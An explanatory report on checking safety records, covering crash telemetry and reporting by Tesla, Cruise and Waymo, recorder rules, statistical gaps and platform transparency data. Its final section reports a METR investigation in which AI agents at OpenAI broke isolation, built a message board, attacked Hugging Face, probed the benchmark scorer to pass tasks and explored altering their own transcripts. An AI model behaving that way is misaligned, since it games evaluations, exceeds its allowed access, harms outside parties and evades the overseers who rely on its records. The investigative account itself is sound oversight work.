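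Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But in a November 2024 agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, while prosecutors deferred the charge. The firm's review gives useful detail about who knew what, but Cruise chose and paid the reviewers. The later admission is stronger evidence about intent because it was against Cruise's interests, although companies also have practical reasons to settle.

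At Cruise, the recording was intact and staff could read it, so forensic recovery would not have solved the problem. A regulator could have caught the omission by obtaining the full recording, instead of relying on the company's presentation, and comparing it with the written account.

Outsiders are better placed when a company openly refuses to disclose information than when it silently omits it, because they know what to ask for. After a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, on 30 September 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it had video, data from the car and the contents of its event data recorder. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* reports that the company withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential, and also withheld whether the road met the system's operating conditions. Tesla confirmed that one of its driver-assistance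 systems was active, but this alone does not establish that the system caused the crash.

Outside access can also support the manufacturer's account. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver said he had been using its Full Self-Driving system. Tesla's head of AI replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, reached the same conclusion about the pedal.

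### Recorders that regulations cover

A standard recorder reduces dependence on one manufacturer's files and formats. The *event data recorder*, or EDR, usually sits in the module that controls the airbags and saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules do not require every car to have an EDR, but they set the minimum data that an installed one must record, including speed, braking, throttle, seat-belt use and the change in speed during impact. The original rule requires five seconds of pre-crash data, sampled twice a second. In December 2024, NHTSA increased this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second for future vehicles.

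An EDR has to lock the data after an airbag deploys so that a later event cannot overwrite them, but it may overwrite data from lesser events. Manufacturers must make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent, a court order or another legal exception to retrieve them.

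The EU has required event data recorders (EDRs) in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Its rules give more weight to anonymity. The recorder must not store information that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may obtain the data for accident research and analysis.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive in limited conditions without the driver constantly watching the road. Cars with such a system must have a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It stores an entry, with the date, the time and in some cases a reason, when:

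- the system switches on or off, or the driver overrides it
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping because the driver has not responded
- the car detects a collision or a serious failure

The regulation sets no single retention period. When the memory fills up, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to national rules on how long the data must remain available. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, requires deletion of comparable data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. National law also determines who may read the entries. The German act lets traffic enforcement authorities request them and gives access to people who need them to pursue a claim after an accident.

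The UN regulation requires the data to be protected against manipulation and readable through a standard interface. The entries must survive a crash as severe as those in specified UN tests, and investigators must be able to retrieve them even if the car's main power supply has failed. These requirements would have addressed several of the difficulties at Key Largo.

Even with both recorders, investigators would still have needed the snapshot. An EDR can show that a car was travelling at 62 miles an hour without braking. A DSSAD can show whether a person or the system was responsible for driving, though Autopilot in 2019 fell outside Regulation 157 because it always required an attentive driver. Neither recorder has to store camera images, detected objects or the path the software planned, so investigators would depend on the manufacturer's files to learn what the car had detected.

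### When a missing record counts against its keeper

An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that a missing record would have been unfavourable to the party that should have kept it. But records also go missing for innocent reasons, such as when a crash damages a chip, a car has no mobile signal, or a program routinely deletes old files.

A missing record is stronger evidence of misconduct when records rarely disappear innocently. Suppose a company has data on 1,000 crashes, half favourable to it and half unfavourable. Routine faults lose 10% of both kinds, and the company destroys 10% of the remaining unfavourable data. That leaves 50 favourable and 95 unfavourable records missing, so a missing record has about a 66% chance of having been unfavourable. If routine faults lost only 1% and the company destroyed data at the same rate, the chance would be about 92%. Unreliable storage therefore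 makes it harder for outsiders to draw any conclusion from a missing record.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only when a party should have preserved electronic data for litigation, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. The court may then order measures to cure any harm to the other side. It must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data before it may instruct a jury to presume that they were unfavourable. A judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016) that the duties to preserve data "do not demand perfection". *Benavides* concerned a different part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying court orders, and the data in that case had survived.

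Courts impose severe penalties for destroying records when the evidence supports them. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued its rival AllRide. AllRide disclosed that it had left automatic deletion on and lost company-wide emails from before mid-March 2019. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) reports that, after an investigation into the destruction, the judge struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against all three.

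A judge can also find deliberate obstruction when the records still exist. In a separate Florida case, court orders from 2023 required Tesla to produce test records. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company handed over more than 5,000 pages in March 2025 that contained none of the requested reports, then 123,000 pages of reports and other testing documents that July. The judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of the orders. That finding affects how much to trust the company's assurances, but it cannot establish what happened to the Key Largo snapshot.

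An investigator who suspects selective deletion can check what else is missing. If a batch job removed the snapshot, other files of the same age should also be gone, and the server's administrative log may show the command. If only one crash's data is missing, an innocent batch deletion is much less likely. Routine deletion is also harder to excuse if it happened after the company knew about a death and a police investigation. Even then, the company may have been careless without having read the data or known that they were unfavourable.

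Allegations of deletion can also be wrong. Lawyers for five police officers injured when a Tesla hit a traffic stop near Houston alleged in a court filing that the company had probably deleted Autopilot data, and Kushner repeated the allegation in his article. The lawyers later said they had learned during discovery that Tesla had not deleted the data, and Kushner corrected the article.

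## Fleet telemetry and which events are counted

Carmakers use crash data to describe a fleet's safety, usually as crashes per million miles. Much of the data is telemetry from the cars. This figure can mislead even if every stored entry is true, because a crash has to pass through several steps before anybody counts it.

### From a collision to a crash rate

Suppose that in one year police record 1,000 crashes in which one maker's driver-assistance system was in use, and that the cars alert the maker only when an airbag deploys.

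| Step | Crashes left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Police record the crash | 1,000 | |
| An airbag triggers an alert | 180 | No airbag fired in 820 |
| The transmitter survives | 170 | The impact destroyed the antenna in 10 |
| The car uploads its data | 160 | 10 cars had no mobile signal |
| The maker's software processes the file | 150 | A database fault hid 10 |
| An analyst attributes the crash to the system | 135 | The driver had switched the system off too early in 15 |

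If the fleet drove 500 million miles with the system on, the maker would publish a rate of 0.27 crashes per million miles, while the rate calculated from police records would be 2 per million miles.

The largest drop in the table, which comes from counting only airbag crashes, may be the least misleading. A maker can state that rule, and readers can compare its figure with airbag crashes in other cars. The fair figure would then be 180 crashes, or 0.36 per million miles. The later losses lower the rate by another quarter, and they have no counterpart in police files because those files don't depend on a car's antenna.

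The mileage can distort the rate too. If a car uploads its mileage every day for two years and then loses its antenna in a crash, the rate includes nearly all its miles but leaves out the crash.

Miles also differ in difficulty. Suppose cars have 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.0 on city streets, with or without the system. If motorways account for 90% of the miles driven with the system and 40% of the miles driven without it, the overall rates are 0.28 crashes per million miles with the system and 0.68 without it. Comparing these rates makes the system appear to prevent 59% of crashes, even though it has no effect.

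### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA ran into several of these gaps when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Staff examined camera video, event data recorders and logs in depth for 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. For the other 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and obtained video and logs for only some.

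| NHTSA's classification | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| The data were insufficient | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
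| Other | 37 |

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, bases its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, the driver would have had at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

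The 131 indeterminate crashes, four of them fatal, make up 14% of the total. The share of crashes that fit NHTSA's three patterns could be from 49% to 63%, depending on what happened in those 131.

NHTSA found that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. A car could send data only if it had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. The data Tesla received came mostly from crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

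The 18% figure covers all makes of car, and a seat-belt tensioner can fire when no airbag does, so the figure does not show what share of Tesla crashes the company learned of. NHTSA identified Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed, but it did not publish how many.

Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes, so Tesla could report more crashes than its rivals simply because it detected more. NHTSA avoided this problem by examining the circumstances of each crash instead of comparing totals. An incomplete record was enough to show a pattern of avoidable crashes, just as one unauthorised email was enough to refute the claim about March, but showing that crashes are rare requires a complete record.

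### The reporting rule and Tesla's late reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash involving driver assistance within five days of learning of it if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, and if one of the following occurred:

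- somebody died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed

For more highly automated vehicles, such as robotaxis, companies must also report crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow and many that only damaged property.

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it has *notice* of the crash, which includes news stories, complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified them. A broken antenna therefore does not remove this duty if the company hears about the crash some other way. But a company that never hears of a crash has no duty to report it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page on which it publishes the data, warns that, for this reason, the reports are not statistically representative.

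In October 2025, NHTSA began an audit after finding many Tesla reports about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 of these reports and asks Tesla to explain each delay. Preliminary information suggested that faulty communication modules in the cars had delayed some of them. NHTSA also understood that certain data sources had failed to identify crashes as intended, and that Tesla was now working through the older data. The letter also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered. It made no finding on whether Tesla had broken the rules. Tesla also failed to find the data file from the Key Largo crash, although the car had sent it successfully.

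NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, leaves the order unchanged. Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports and add to companies' work, and that "cryptographic audit ledgers" fell outside the scope of a reporting rule. It also declined to collect mileage, because it uses the order to detect defects early, not to compare companies. It can request mileage in a later investigation, and it checks police files, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. These are reasonable grounds for an early-warning system, but without mileage data the public can't calculate a crash rate. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

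Changes to the reporting rule can alter the trend in reported crashes. The 2021 order also covered driver-assistance crashes after which a vehicle was towed, but the 2025 version covers them only if they meet another condition. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that these systems had become safer.

### What the public files leave out

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the system version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has submitted nearly 4,000 driver-assistance reports, roughly 85% of the industry's total, though he notes that Tesla drivers probably also cover the most miles with such systems. He calculates that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9%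 of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

Lambert's news site, Electrek, is trying to identify the crashes from the details that remain, such as the city, month, road, speed and time of day. Its reporters search the local press for a fatal crash that matches. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three further matches that November. Because this method starts from Tesla's reports, it can restore details missing from them but cannot find a crash that Tesla never reported.

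Without a narrative, readers may know that a system was engaged but not what it did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla withheld the reasons.

Tesla's robotaxi reports show how much crash narratives can change the interpretation of a crash count. By February 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes in Austin, Texas, since the service began there in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The narratives became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which summarises TechCrunch's findings, reports that in at least two crashes an employee was driving the car remotely. One employee drove up a kerb into a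 metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. A reader who had only the count would probably have blamed the software for both crashes, but the narratives revealed a risk in Tesla's remote driving.

### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla defines engagement more narrowly in its safety statistics than NHTSA does. Tesla counts a crash as involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced driver-assistance system, only if FSD was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's limit is 30 seconds. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels about 450 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30.

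The difference matters when a system creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes over too late. Suppose a car drifts towards a barrier, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car slides for seven seconds before hitting something. NHTSA would treat the system as engaged, but Tesla would not. NHTSA's definition also includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, since a driver may believe the car is steering when it isn't.

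NHTSA's Autopilot data give some idea of how many crashes fall between the two limits. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later, so a five-second limit could have missed up to 12 of the 55, or 22%. This was an unusual type of crash, though, and the share for FSD could be quite different.

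The choice of which crashes to count against the system can affect both sides of a comparison. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes with the system on and 100 with it off, over equal mileage. In 15 of the first 100, the driver had switched the system off 5 to 30 seconds before impact. If the maker moves those 15 into the manual group, the comparison becomes 85 crashes against 115, and the system looks 26% safer than manual driving.

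A long window, by contrast, can count crashes the system did not cause. A driver might switch the system off, turn into a side street and hit a parked car 25 seconds later through carelessness alone. NHTSA can discard such a case when it investigates, and it keeps the 30-second limit partly to allow for confusion about who is in control. A published rate would include the case without that review. A maker could show how much its rate depends on the limit by publishing the count for both the short and the long window.

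### The senators' criticisms of Tesla's figures

US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 to examine Tesla's safety claims. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) draws heavily on a Reuters investigation. The letter cites a claim by Tesla's finance chief that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and a chart in which Elon Musk promised "85% less crashes".

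Besides the five-second limit, the senators object that Tesla compared its airbag crashes with national figures for crashes that led to a tow. The national category is broader, and figures for airbag crashes were available. If, for example, 18 of every 100 police-reported crashes set off an airbag and 40 led to a tow, an average fleet would seem to have 55% fewer crashes than average.

The senators also point out that Tesla compares its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are older on average and lack many modern safety features. Comparing Teslas with other makers' new cars would separate the effect of FSD from the effect of driving a newer car. Finally, they argue that Tesla's telemetry may omit some of the worst crashes, because a transmitter destroyed in a crash can't send data.

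Tesla's safety report acknowledges part of this last point. According to the letter, the report warns that poor connectivity and damage to a car's communication systems may affect which events Tesla captures. The warning does not indicate how many crashes may be missing. The senators did not calculate how much each choice changes Tesla's figure, so their criticisms undermine the "10x safer" claim but do not show that FSD is less safe than a human driver.

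They asked NHTSA to reply by 6 July. In its May notice, NHTSA had already declined to require mileage data and treated misleading marketing as outside the scope of that proceeding.

### Estimating the crashes that nobody recorded

If two parties record crashes separately, statisticians can use the overlap between their records to estimate how many crashes both missed. They call this *capture-recapture*, after a way of counting animals in which biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

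Suppose a maker's telemetry contains 60 crashes, police files contain 50, and 30 crashes appear in both. The police recorded half of the crashes in the telemetry. If they also recorded half of all the others, their 50 crashes are half of the total:

*N* = (*n₁* × *n₂*) ÷ *m* = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two files and *m* is the number of crashes in both. The files contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different crashes, so about 20 of the estimated 100 are in neither. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115 for the total.

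The larger danger is that the files are not independent. Severe crashes are more likely both to fire an airbag and to bring the police. Suppose there were really 200 crashes, 40 severe and 160 minor:

| | Total | In telemetry | In police files | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Minor | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the formula still gives 100. The true total is now 200, because 120 crashes are in neither file instead of 20. An analyst who knew how severe each recorded crash was could apply the formula to each severity group separately and get the correct totals, 40 and 160.

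The estimate can also be too high if the worst crashes destroy the transmitter. Suppose there were 90 crashes, and 10 were so violent that no car sent data, though the police recorded all 10. Of the other 80, telemetry recorded 60, the police recorded 40, and both recorded 30. The total counts are again 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate is still 100, which is 10 too high even though the telemetry missed the 10 worst crashes.

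Totals of 90, 100 and 200 therefore all fit the same records, and the three counts alone are not enough to choose between them. Matching errors add to the uncertainty. If an analyst missed five of the 30 shared crashes, perhaps because a record lacked the time or place, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120. Police also have to record whether the system was on, and an officer may know this only from the driver.

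NHTSA counted 467 Autopilot crashes, of which 259 appeared in material from Tesla and 421 in media stories or reports under the Standing General Order. The two groups overlap heavily, but the published totals cannot be treated as two independent sources because Tesla writes its own reports under the order.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are records that originate outside the car. People who are injured or whose cars are damaged have a reason to file a claim whether or not an airbag deployed, and insurers have to track what they pay. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re jointly wrote research that used liability claims to compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. The analysis is therefore not independent of Waymo, even if the claims come from outsiders.

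Insurance claims are also an imperfect record of crashes. Drivers often settle minor collisions privately, but may be more willing to claim against a large company. Serious injury claims can take years to resolve, which makes a new fleet's record look better at first. The comparison also depends on mileage figures from Waymo. Still, these problems have little to do with antennas or software, so agreement between claims and telemetry would be better evidence than either alone.

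### School-bus cameras in Austin

Some dangerous driving doesn't cause a crash, so it leads to no claim, airbag alert or report under NHTSA's order. In Austin, cameras that belonged to neither Waymo nor its passengers recorded Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing.

According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, every bus in the Austin school district carries several cameras. Software picks out likely violations and sends the video to a contractor, Bus Patrol, whose staff filter it before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. By January 2026, Waymo vehicles had received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations issued since the start of the school year. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine more cases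 in Atlanta.

Waymo did not dispute the footage. It told CBS News that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The footage cannot settle that comparison because it shows how many violations occurred, but not how often Waymo cars and human-driven cars each encountered a stopped bus.

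A police official in the district said that about 98% of those who received one citation did not receive a second. This is weaker evidence against Waymo than it seems. Suppose Waymo's fleet met 10,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 24 of them, a rate of 0.24%. A human driver with the same rate who met 20 stopped buses would have only about a 5% chance of even one violation. Few such drivers would have a second violation, even though they passed stopped buses at the same rate as Waymo.

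The cameras were more useful for testing Waymo's claim that it had fixed the problem. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. The Austin cameras recorded four more violations between 11 December and 12 January. One clear video from after the update was enough to show that the fix had not eliminated the behaviour, regardless of the total number of encounters.

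It is harder to tell whether the fix reduced the behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the filing, adds that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But the period after the update may also have been longer than the period before it. If there were 20 violations in the 13 weeks before the update and 25 in the 40 school weeks after it, most would have come after it even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%. If the fleet also grew, the rate per vehicle would have fallen further.

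The cameras also could not show why a car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on the violation of 12 January. The Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, one of six vehicles to pass the bus. The bus's video could show the car stopping and then driving on, but investigators needed its exchange with the worker to learn that a person had given it the wrong answer.

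## What an independent audit can establish

An independent audit is an examination by people who don't work for the company being audited. Federal investigators had to rely on records held by Waymo to learn why its car passed the bus. Outsiders without a safety agency's powers usually need a company's permission to see such records, and the company can attach conditions. How much an audit can establish depends on those conditions as well as on the auditors' skill and honesty.

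### Five questions about independence

An auditor can be a separate organisation and still depend on the company it audits. Five questions help to show how far:

- Who decides which events and questions the audit covers?
- Who selects the data?
- Who controls access to systems and staff?
- Who pays?
- Who decides what the auditor may publish?

An audit can give the auditor strong control over the data without giving the public a result to read. In a test of Google's Gemini models, the auditing organisation AVERI kept its questions secret from Google, and Google kept the model's weights secret from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that hardware attestation let both sides approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered a protected environment at Google. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, so Google could neither prepare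 for the questions nor adjust the grades. But AVERI's report to Google was confidential, and nobody published a safety score.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader framework with four levels of assurance for outside assessments of AI companies. The corresponding author works at AVERI, which has an interest in such audits becoming common.

Control over the data matters most when an auditor examines only a sample. Suppose the firm in the email example sent 10,000 emails in March, and 200 of them, all from the sales department, had no approval. The firm gives the auditor 300 emails from the legal department. The auditor checks each one against the authorisation server's log and correctly finds that all 300 had approval. A random sample of 300 from the whole firm would have contained about six unapproved emails on average, with about a 0.2% chance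 of containing none.

The auditor in this example is honest and careful, and every finding is true. The firm may be honest too, and may have sent the legal department's emails because they were the easiest to export. The error comes from applying a finding about the legal department to the whole firm.

### Comparing a platform's own reports

Outsiders can sometimes test a company's data without its permission by comparing two accounts the company has published. The EU's Digital Services Act makes this possible for large social media platforms. Since September 2023, they have had to send a public database a record of each moderation action in the EU, such as removing a post. They must also publish periodic reports with totals.

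In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They studied each platform separately because combined figures would mostly have described TikTok, which had supplied more than 60% of the records in an earlier study. For each platform, they examined the number of actions, grounds, restrictions, kinds of content, delays and use of automation. They then compared the records with each platform's own reports.

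A remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. X, Facebook and Instagram all reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports, but their database records described actions that were not fully automated. These descriptions conflict unless they define "fully automated" differently, which they might, for instance if software finds a post and a person confirms its removal. Trujillo and colleagues also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what the platforms had to report, so some of the inconsistency may come from the database's design rather than from how the platforms filled it in.

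Some errors are visible within a single report. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) added up the categories of removed content in four of Instagram's reports and compared each sum with the printed total.

| Instagram's report | Printed total | Amount missing from the listed categories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76,298,413 | 71,400,270 | 94% |
| Second | 37,039,411 | 1,370,980 | 4% |
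| Third | 12,136,947 | 1,253,173 | 10% |
| Fourth | 6,760,857 | 147,746 | 2% |

Instagram labelled its totals as including "other violations", so the gaps don't prove that it miscounted. The first report has no row for spam. In the second, spam accounts for 29.6 million of the 37 million removals, so much of the first gap may also be spam. But EU rules require the total to equal the sum of the categories, and a reader of the first report can't tell why Instagram removed 94% of the content. The study has a small inconsistency, because the rows it prints for the fourth report leave a gap of 92,702, not 147,746.

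Sekwenz and colleagues call this a test of internal consistency. They also compare different kinds of report, and reports from different periods. They found major discrepancies when they compared Instagram's second and third reports with its database records. One table in Instagram's reports combined its figures with Facebook's, while the tables beside it covered Instagram alone. An analyst who overlooked the difference could mistake a change of definition for missing data.

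The European Commission then introduced standard templates for the reports, starting with the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested whether the templates had helped, using the new reports and 630.27 million database records from the same eight platforms. All eight still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some platforms used different procedures for the two kinds of report and so submitted conflicting information. Facebook and Instagram, which appear to share a reporting system, sent no records for two days at the end of July and caught up on 1 August.

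The most revealing check in the 2026 study compared a platform's user count with figures that no platform had produced. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. Official statistics gave about 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month, so YouTube could have had at most about 28.5 million users. In its report, Google blamed possible overcounting on the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figures were for signed-in users. Google also said that users should not generally outnumber residents and businesses combined. The reported figure exceeded both that limit and the maximum from official statistics.

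Agreement between a platform's database records and its report is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts, but a software fault keeps 1 million of them out of its internal log. If the records and the report both draw on that log, both will wrongly show 9 million removals. An auditor could catch the error with a record made independently of that log, such as a set of test posts whose removal outsiders had observed.

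The database can't supply that second record because its entries describe actions without identifying the posts or users involved. This protects privacy but also prevents an outsider from checking whether a post broke the rule the platform cited.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An auditor with inside access can check individual actions. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be exploited. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

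METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them as a contractor. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The terms that METR disclosed answer the five questions about independence in different ways:

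| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. |
| Who selected the data? | OpenAI's staff, at first by their own search and later by one similar to METR's proposal. |
| Who controlled access? | OpenAI. The investigators could request data but could not query OpenAI's systems themselves. |
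| Who paid? | METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. |
| Who controlled publication? | METR could describe the scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. |

METR did not examine some of what the public might most want to know: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the intruders got, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed period or questions.

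METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That gives readers more assurance than an unexplained redaction would, because METR had read the material. Readers still can't check every quotation, because METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

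A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like the National Transportation Safety Board's, required by law if necessary. The criticism applies to the limits on scope and publication, and does not show that METR's account of the events within that scope is wrong.

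### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could pass tasks they believed were impossible, and less often to steal answers. The investigators had an AI reviewer classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. The agents also explored ways to alter their own transcripts.

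Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

Logs seldom record motives. The chains of thought gave the investigators evidence about why the agents acted, but only if the written reasoning reflected what drove the behaviour. An agent can also have a motive it never writes down, so finding little talk of deceiving people doesn't show that the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

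### How much of the activity the investigators saw

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection is useful for learning how an attack worked but a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part, because it over-represents those that did.

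The investigators tested the selection on their second visit, on 5 and 6 August. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched the about 285 transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages, and found the agents for only three of them. Financial auditors test completeness in the same way, by checking whether customers' orders appear in the ledger.

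Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. It put the share at roughly 30% after allowing for traceable messages that the search had missed. The investigators had therefore worked with less than a third of the relevant activity during two visits.

METR asked OpenAI for broader data on 3 August but was willing to publish without them if it could describe the gap. OpenAI first chose that option because assembling the data would take substantial time. After repeating the test, OpenAI invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, a simple selection rule covered agents of the two models whose transcripts mentioned the message board during the period.

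Once they had about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, identified a likely or certain author for six more, and could not identify an author for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though a sample of 100 could give this result by chance if the true figure were about 95%. Many transcripts were incomplete, often because an agent's computer environment had been reset, so they held only a little over 90% of the activity.

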